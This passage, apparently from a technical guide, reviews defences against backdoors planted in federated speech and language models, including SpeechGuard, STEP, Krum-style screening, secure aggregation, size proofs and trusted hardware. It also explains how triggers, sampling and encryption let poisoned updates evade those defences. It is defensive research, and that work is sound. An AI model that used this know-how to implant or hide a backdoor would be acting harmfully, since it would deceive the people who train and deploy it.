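In the second stage, SpeechGuard tries to repair the flagged recordings. A small network finds the spectrogram cells where the trigger is probably stronger than the speech and sets them to zero. SpeechGuard then converts the remaining cells back to audio, and the model classifies the result. This cut the attack success rate from at least 98% to below 10%, and the model recognised 61% to 95% of the repaired recordings correctly. The repair worked worst against random noise, which overlaps with speech at many frequencies. Accuracy on clean recordings that were repaired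 by mistake fell by up to 36 percentage points.

Neither stage is ready for a speech recogniser. The entropy formula assumes a short list of classes. To train the repair network, the defender needs clean counterparts of triggered recordings, which the paper typically takes from recordings with the same label. It is easy to find another recording of the word "stop", but two people rarely say the same long sentence. A voice trigger would also survive the repair, since the network is meant to preserve speech.

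### How STEP uses two kinds of disturbance

Some triggers stop working when other speech is mixed in, so a test like SpeechGuard's can miss them. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second test. The method needs only the model's chosen label, not its probabilities.

1. Record the label for the original recording.
2. Mix the recording with random speech at three strengths, five times each, and record how often the label changes. A trigger that dominates the model makes changes unusually rare.
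3. Apply 11 milder distortions, including noise, echo, filtering and changes of speed, and record whether each one changes the label. A fragile trigger makes changes unusually common.
4. Score both sets of results with detectors trained only on clean recordings.
5. Combine the two scores, giving more weight to the one that varies less among clean recordings, and flag the recording if the total exceeds a threshold.

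Wang and colleagues first tested seven attacks on a speaker-identification network called x-vector, then tried other models and tasks. In the table, detection accuracy is the probability that a triggered recording gets a higher score than a clean one. The error rate is measured at the threshold where missed triggers and false alarms are equally common.

| Model | Task | Detection accuracy | Error rate |
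|---|---|---|---|
| x-vector | Speaker identification | 97.9% | 4.5% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | Speaker identification | 98.3% | 3.6% |
| x-vector | Spoken commands | 97.5% | 4.4% |
| Convolutional network | Spoken commands | 92.6% | 10.6% |
| Recurrent network | Spoken commands | 91.5% | 11.7% |
| d-vector | Speaker verification | 99.8% | 1.2% |

Both tests were necessary. For a trigger that imitates the echo of a particular room, mixing in speech gave a detection accuracy of 58%, little better than chance, while the milder distortions gave 94%. In the main experiment, STEP had an average error rate of 4.5%, compared with 13.5% for STRIP, the method on which SpeechGuard's first stage builds. STEP also caught every working trigger that Wang and colleagues played through a loudspeaker and recorded on three phones.

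False alarms would still be a problem in everyday use. If one recording in 10,000 contained a trigger, an error rate of 4.5% would produce about 450 false alarms for each trigger. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more triggers.

None of the models in the table is a Transformer, and none produces transcripts. Wang and colleagues leave transcription to future work and suggest measuring how much the text changes, for example by its character error rate. Ordinary transcripts also change with noise, probably more for accents the model handles badly. A client would therefore need to set the threshold using its own user's recordings. If the backdoor only adds a phrase to an otherwise correct transcript, the device should also look for words that stay the same whatever speech it mixes in.

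### Where each check can run

| Check | Where it can run | Audio it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Voice-activity filter | Client | The recording about to go through the model |
| SpeechGuard or STEP, once adapted to transcripts | Client | The same recording, plus clean recordings to set the threshold |
| Search for poisoned training examples | Client | The client's recordings and transcripts |
| Test of a new global model on the user's voice | Client | A few stored recordings with correct transcripts |
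| Tests with public speech and added sounds | Server or client | Public recordings |
| Comparison of encoder, connector and language-model updates | Server | None, but it needs individual updates |
| Further training on clean speech | Server or client | Trusted recordings with transcripts |

A federated server never receives the clients' training audio, so it can't search it for clicks or compare it with the transcripts. If the finished product sends speech to a server for transcription, that server could run STEP or a voice-activity filter, but users would give up some of the privacy that federated learning was meant to protect.

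Only the comparison of updates conflicts with secure aggregation. The server can still examine the combined change in each component and test the new global model on public speech. Clients could test the model on their own speech and report whether it passed, without sending any recordings. Malicious clients could submit false reports, so the server should investigate a complaint before rejecting a model.

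Checks during use protect the device they run on, whatever the other clients do, whereas a malicious client can skip cleaning its training data. However, the device must do the extra computation itself. STEP runs the model 26 extra times for each recording, which may be acceptable for an occasional command but could be too slow for continuous dictation on a phone.

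## How to test whether a defence has transferred

Few published studies test backdoor defences on federated language Transformers, and their results partly conflict. There appear to be none on federated speech recognisers, so anyone who needs a defence for either kind of model will probably have to test it themselves. Comparing the new result with the published one on images isn't enough, because too much changes between the two tests.

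### Four changes at once

| | Typical image test | Typical language or speech project |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Convolutional network | Transformer |
| Data | Images with one label each | Text or sound, often with a whole sentence as the output |
| Training | All weights, often from random starting values | A pretrained model, trained in full or through LoRA adapters |
| Threat | A pixel pattern planted by malicious clients | Words, sentence structures, sounds or voices, sometimes in honest clients' data |

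Any of these changes could make a defence fail or improve it. For example, Multi-Krum handled rare-word triggers better on BERT than on small text networks, but BERT also had pretrained weights and far more parameters.

Most defences start with image classifiers. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences against poisoning in general and found that they relied on image-classification datasets. About 30% used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits so simple that models trained on it resist many attacks without any defence. About half gave all clients similar data. Testing with uneven data matters even more for large language models, which Jiang and colleagues describe as more sensitive to it than traditional federated models. Their clients may also work on different tasks, such as translation and question answering, which makes honest updates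 differ more.

### Changing one thing at a time

A defender can separate the four changes with a series of experiments:

1. Reproduce the published result with the original convolutional network, images and attack.
2. Replace the network with a Vision Transformer and keep everything else the same.
3. Move to text, using a Transformer of similar size with random starting weights. A single inserted word is the closest match to a small pixel pattern.
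4. Start from pretrained weights instead, then freeze them and train only adapters.
5. Change the threat, first to sentence and paraphrase triggers, then to poisoned data held by honest clients.

Comparing an LSTM with a Transformer on the same text also tests the effect of architecture on the kind of data the defence is meant to handle. For speech, both networks should transcribe the same recordings, because comparing an LSTM that verifies speakers with a Transformer that transcribes speech would change the task as well as the architecture. The Vision Transformer studies described earlier compared architectures on the same images, but without federated clients.

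The third step can only be approximate, since a pixel pattern has no exact equivalent in text. The defender can at least adjust the amount of poison until the attack works equally well on both undefended models. Otherwise a weak attack could be mistaken for a strong defence. When Khan and colleagues simulated a federation of 342,477 Stack Overflow users, with 50 in each round, their poisoning attack had no effect even on plain averaging.

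Each run also has to last long enough for the attack to take effect. *EmInspector* (2024) attacked several networks with the same images and the same share of malicious clients. The attack success rate rose fastest in ResNet18, more slowly in ResNet34 and slowest in ResNet50, so a short test could have made the largest network look the safest.

It helps to run the defence with its original settings, to test whether it works as published, and again after retuning, to test whether its underlying idea works. A clipping limit chosen for a five-layer image network has no particular meaning for BERT, so failure with the old limit is weak evidence against clipping itself. The defender should tune the defence on one trigger and test it on others.

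Some failures appear only when two changes coincide. Suppose switching the trigger from a rare word to a sentence raises the attack success rate by 10 percentage points on an LSTM but by 60 on a Transformer. Only a test of all four combinations of trigger and model would reveal this.

Random variation between runs can also hide a real difference or create a false one. Under Dim-Krum, the attack success rate had a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percentage points between runs. With a standard deviation of 15 points, estimating the difference between two networks to within 10 points at 95% confidence takes about 18 runs per network.

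The attack code needs checking too. Dao and colleagues found that most image attacks add the trigger after the program has rescaled the pixel values, whereas a real attacker has to change the original image. One attack also used pixel values that no real image could produce, and it became much weaker when they corrected this. Text tests should add the trigger before the program splits the text into tokens, and speech tests should add it to the recording before the program computes a spectrogram. Dao and colleagues also report that *Neurotoxin* used the same poisoned data for training and testing, so its success rates may partly reflect memorised examples.

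### What to measure

**Backdoor effect.** Let $s_1$ be the share of triggered inputs that give the attacker's output, and $s_0$ the share for the same inputs without the trigger. All these inputs should have a different correct output. A trigger can also confuse a model that has no backdoor, so the defender should subtract the same difference for a model trained without poison:

$$E=(s_1-s_0)_{\text{tested}}-(s_1-s_0)_{\text{clean}}$$

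If the tested model gives the attacker's output for 40% of inputs with the trigger and 12% without it, and the clean model does so for 15% and 10%, the backdoor effect is $(40-12)-(15-10)=23$ percentage points. Reporting only the tested model's rate with the trigger would hide cases like FedGraph's jailbreak test, where the trigger made almost no difference.

**Main-task performance** is usually measured by accuracy for a classifier. For a speech recogniser, the measure is word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The average can hide serious harm to a small group, so the defender should also report performance by dialect, accent or language. Only 4% of the papers that Khan and colleagues reviewed reported results for individual clients.

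**Honest clients excluded.** An evaluation of a screening defence should report the share of honest clients that the defence discards, again for each group. Suppose 90 honest clients speak one dialect and ten speak another, and the defence discards five of the first group and eight of the second. The overall rate is 13%, but the rates for the two groups are about 6% and 80%.

Published detection figures do not always give this share. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues defines the "true positive rate" as the fraction of discarded clients that were malicious, which is usually called precision. A filter that discards all ten malicious clients and ten of 990 honest ones (about 1%) would score only 50% on this measure.

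To measure persistence, the test should continue after the malicious clients leave, with the defence still running, and record how many rounds the backdoor takes to fade, if it fades at all. Dao and colleagues, for example, attack an already converged model for 300 rounds, then train it for another 300 without attackers.

The defender should measure server time and memory with the intended model and number of clients, since the 4 to 63 seconds that Kim and colleagues measured on GPT-2 are a poor guide to other set-ups. The totals should include the time and memory used on the clients' devices.

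### How sampling changes the number of attackers

A federation of hospitals or banks may have fewer than 100 clients, all of which take part in every round, while a keyboard app may have millions and use only a small fraction of them in each round. Khan and colleagues found that only 24% of papers tested the second setting. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) note in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that most earlier studies of robust averaging use every client in every round.

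Suppose 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random. The number of malicious clients in the round, $X$, follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(X=k)=\frac{\binom{40}{k}\binom{60}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}}$$

The probability of a malicious majority is the sum for $k$ from 6 to 10:

$$P(X\ge6)\approx0.1081+0.0369+0.0079+0.0009+0.00005\approx0.154$$

The attackers therefore make up a majority of the participating clients in about 15% of rounds, and exactly half in another 21%. The table gives the same calculation for smaller numbers of malicious clients. When ten clients take part, Krum's condition fails if four or more are malicious.

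| Malicious clients out of 100 | Rounds with at least 4 of 10 malicious | Rounds with a malicious majority | Chance of at least one such majority in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 0.003% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 11% | 0.4% | 33% |
| 30 | 35% | 3.9% | 98% |
| 40 | 63% | 15.4% | Almost 100% |

The last column uses the formula $1-(1-P)^{100}$, where $P$ is the chance of a majority in one round. *FedVal* (2023) applies the same formula to rounds of 30 clients. (Its example is meant to cover rounds with more than 40% malicious clients, but it starts counting at nine of 30 instead of 13, which greatly overstates the risk.)

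A test with ten clients, four of them malicious, never has a malicious majority if every client takes part in every round. FedGraph's main tests worked this way. If a system instead samples ten clients per round from a larger pool with the same 40% malicious share, some rounds can include six or more malicious clients. In those rounds, a filter that keeps a group of at least six similar clients could do more harm than good. If six clients are malicious and the filter keeps exactly those six, they get all the weight, compared with 60% under plain averaging. One such round may be enough to implant a backdoor that persists. A fair test therefore samples clients as the real system would and reports results by the number of malicious clients in the round.

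Larger rounds reduce this risk. Allouah and colleagues prove that the number of malicious clients stays at or below a limit $\hat b$ in all $T$ rounds, with probability at least $p$, if the number of clients per round $\hat n$ satisfies

$$\hat n\ \ge\ \min\left\{n,\ \frac{\ln\big(T/(1-p)\big)}{D(\hat b/\hat n,\ b/n)}\right\}$$

Here $b$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, and $D(\alpha,\beta)=\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}$ measures how far apart two proportions are. For 99% confidence that attackers never make up half of the selected clients in any of 100 rounds, the formula requires 21 clients per round if 10 of 100 are malicious, 45 if 20 are, and all 100 if 40 are. The last figure is higher than necessary, since 40 attackers can never make up half of 81 clients.

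Real systems can use far larger rounds. Google trained a Japanese model for Gboard, its Android keyboard, using 6,500 of 17.8 million devices in each round (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*). If 40% of the 17.8 million were malicious, the malicious share of a round would typically be within about 0.6 percentage points of 40%, so a majority would be practically impossible.

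However, sampling in practice isn't uniform. In Google's earlier system, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices contributed to the Japanese model, and devices that were available more often were more likely to take part. An attacker could exploit this by keeping its devices plugged in and online. If 1% of available devices were malicious and all of them contributed, they would make up about 4% of the contributors.

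Google's figures also suggest that Dim-Krum's memory of earlier scores would help little on phones. In Google's earlier system, no device took part more than eight times in 5,000 rounds of training an English keyboard model.

### Why secure aggregation conflicts with screening

A client's update can reveal information about its data, so many systems use secure aggregation to hide individual updates from the server. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) describes the original method, in which every pair of clients shares a random mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. If $r_{ij}$ is the mask shared by clients $i$ and $j$, with $i<j$, client $i$ sends

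$$y_i=\Delta_i+\sum_{j>i}r_{ij}-\sum_{j<i}r_{ji}$$

Each $y_i$ looks random, but every mask appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so $\sum_i y_i=\sum_i\Delta_i$.

With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the clients' updates, which is not enough for a screening defence. Updates of 1, 1, 1 and 9 sum to 12, and so do four updates of 3. The medians are 1 and 3, and only the first group has an outlier, but the server receives the same number in both cases. Krum, FLAME and FedGraph need distances or similarities between clients' updates, which the server can't calculate from the sum. The server can still check the global model, and clients can still clean the data on their devices. The benchmark of Dao and colleagues assumes a server that can read every update, so its results for screening defences do not apply to systems with secure aggregation.

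In principle, cryptography can compute distances and medians without revealing the updates. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, explain why this takes so much computation. The steps must be the same whatever the values are, because a shortcut would reveal something about them. Even comparing two numbers is therefore slow, and a median requires many comparisons for every parameter.

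Researchers have nevertheless built systems that combine Krum-type rules with such cryptography. *PRoVeFL* (2026) splits the work between two servers that check each other. For Krum, each server performs one exponentiation and one pairing, a slower operation, for each parameter it checks. GPT-2 Medium has 355 million parameters, so with the work split, each server would need about 178 million pairings per round. Assuming one millisecond per pairing, this would take about two days on a single processor core. It also needs two servers that do not collude, which few organisations can realistically provide.

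Making a defence easier to verify can also change how it works. To let outsiders check that a server had screened clients correctly, Lesaignoux and colleagues replaced the complex steps of an earlier defence with a similarity threshold. Across their tests, the new version lost an average of 2.7 percentage points of accuracy under attack, compared with 1.8 for the original. They did not test hidden triggers, and their server still reads every update. A defence simplified in this way needs new backdoor tests.

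### Proving the size of an update

An option that needs fewer resources is to let each client prove that its update is within a size limit without revealing the update. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) combines such proofs with secure aggregation. The server removes clients whose proofs fail and adds up the remaining updates. In some earlier systems, the server had to abandon the round when it detected cheating, so a single malicious client could block training.

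For an update of about 16,000 numbers, the size proofs took a client 7.9 seconds on one thread of an Apple M4 processor. Armadillo's other proofs took another 7 seconds. Checking them added only about 15 milliseconds per client on the server. The client's time roughly doubled whenever the update doubled in length, which suggests the following times for larger models:

| Update | Trained numbers | Size proofs | All proofs |
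|---|---|---|---|
| Longest tested | About 16,000 | 7.9 seconds | 15 seconds |
| LLaMA2-7B adapter from the FedGraph tests | 16.8 million | 2.2 hours | 4.2 hours |
| GPT-2 Medium, all weights | 355 million | 2 days | 4 days |

The last two rows are extrapolations. Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models and explicitly exclude large language models. Encryption would also increase the upload for the LLaMA adapter from about 67 megabytes to more than 500.

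Encrypting adapters without proving their magnitude is much more manageable. *FedShield-LLM* (2025) gives an example in which adapters reduce the upload from 1,200 to 120 megabytes, and packs about 30 million encrypted numbers into a few thousand blocks. But encryption alone does not stop a malicious client from sending an update of very large magnitude.

A valid proof only enforces clipping, which did little against backdoors in BERT and GPT-2. Separate proofs for each layer could enforce per-layer clipping, but this has not been tested against backdoors.

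### Screening inside trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that hides data from the machine's operator and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Screening updates inside one could use ordinary code and would require less work from clients than cryptographic methods do. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) makes this comparison for summing updates.

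Google has already moved Gboard training into such hardware. Daly and colleagues describe the process:

1. A phone checks a public log that lists the programs allowed to use its data.
2. It encrypts its training data and uploads them once.
3. The protected machines decrypt the data, run the approved program and release only results with privacy noise.

Training an English model took three weeks, compared with two months for the previous production model.

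This design also changes the threat, because phones send training data instead of updates. A malicious client can no longer enlarge its update or confine it to chosen weights, but it can still upload poisoned text. Because all the data are in one protected place, the program could in principle search them for poison with a method such as GraCeFul, which was designed for centralised data. Daly and colleagues do not describe any backdoor defence, and adding one would require rechecking the privacy guarantee, since removing one person's data could affect whether the filter keeps someone else's.

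The largest model Google has trained this way has 10 million parameters, about a thirty-fifth as many as GPT-2 Medium. Training ran on as few as 14 machines. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need graphics processors inside the protected environment and faster communication between machines. They acknowledge that current trusted hardware has known security weaknesses. *Private Computation Space* (2026) also mentions slow start-up and memory delays, but these matter less when the server runs for a long time.

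### A table for reviewers

| Claim | Evidence needed | Common shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| The defence works on Transformers | An older network and a Transformer tested on the same data, with equally strong attacks | Architecture and data change together |
| It works on text | Rare-word, sentence, syntax and paraphrase triggers | Only rare words |
| It works on speech recognition | Transcripts, word error rates, and both sound and voice triggers | The model verifies speakers or classifies commands |
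| It works with LoRA adapters | Tests at the intended rank, including a check of the averaged adapter | Results from training all the weights |
| It removes the backdoor | The backdoor effect compared with a clean model, during the attack and long after it | One success rate, measured when the attack ends |
| It spares honest clients | Exclusion rates and main-task performance by dialect, accent or language | One average over all clients |
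| It tolerates a given share of attackers | Random sampling, with results by the number of attackers in each round | Every client takes part, or the server knows how many are malicious |
| It handles poisoned data | Affected clients as a minority and as a majority | Only malicious clients |
| It withstands informed attackers | Attacks designed to evade this defence | Simple attacks, as in about 40% of the papers Khan and colleagues reviewed |
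| It works with secure aggregation | The whole protocol running, with costs for clients and server | The defence reads individual updates |
| It is practical for large models | Time and memory at the intended model size and number of clients | Timings from a small image network |
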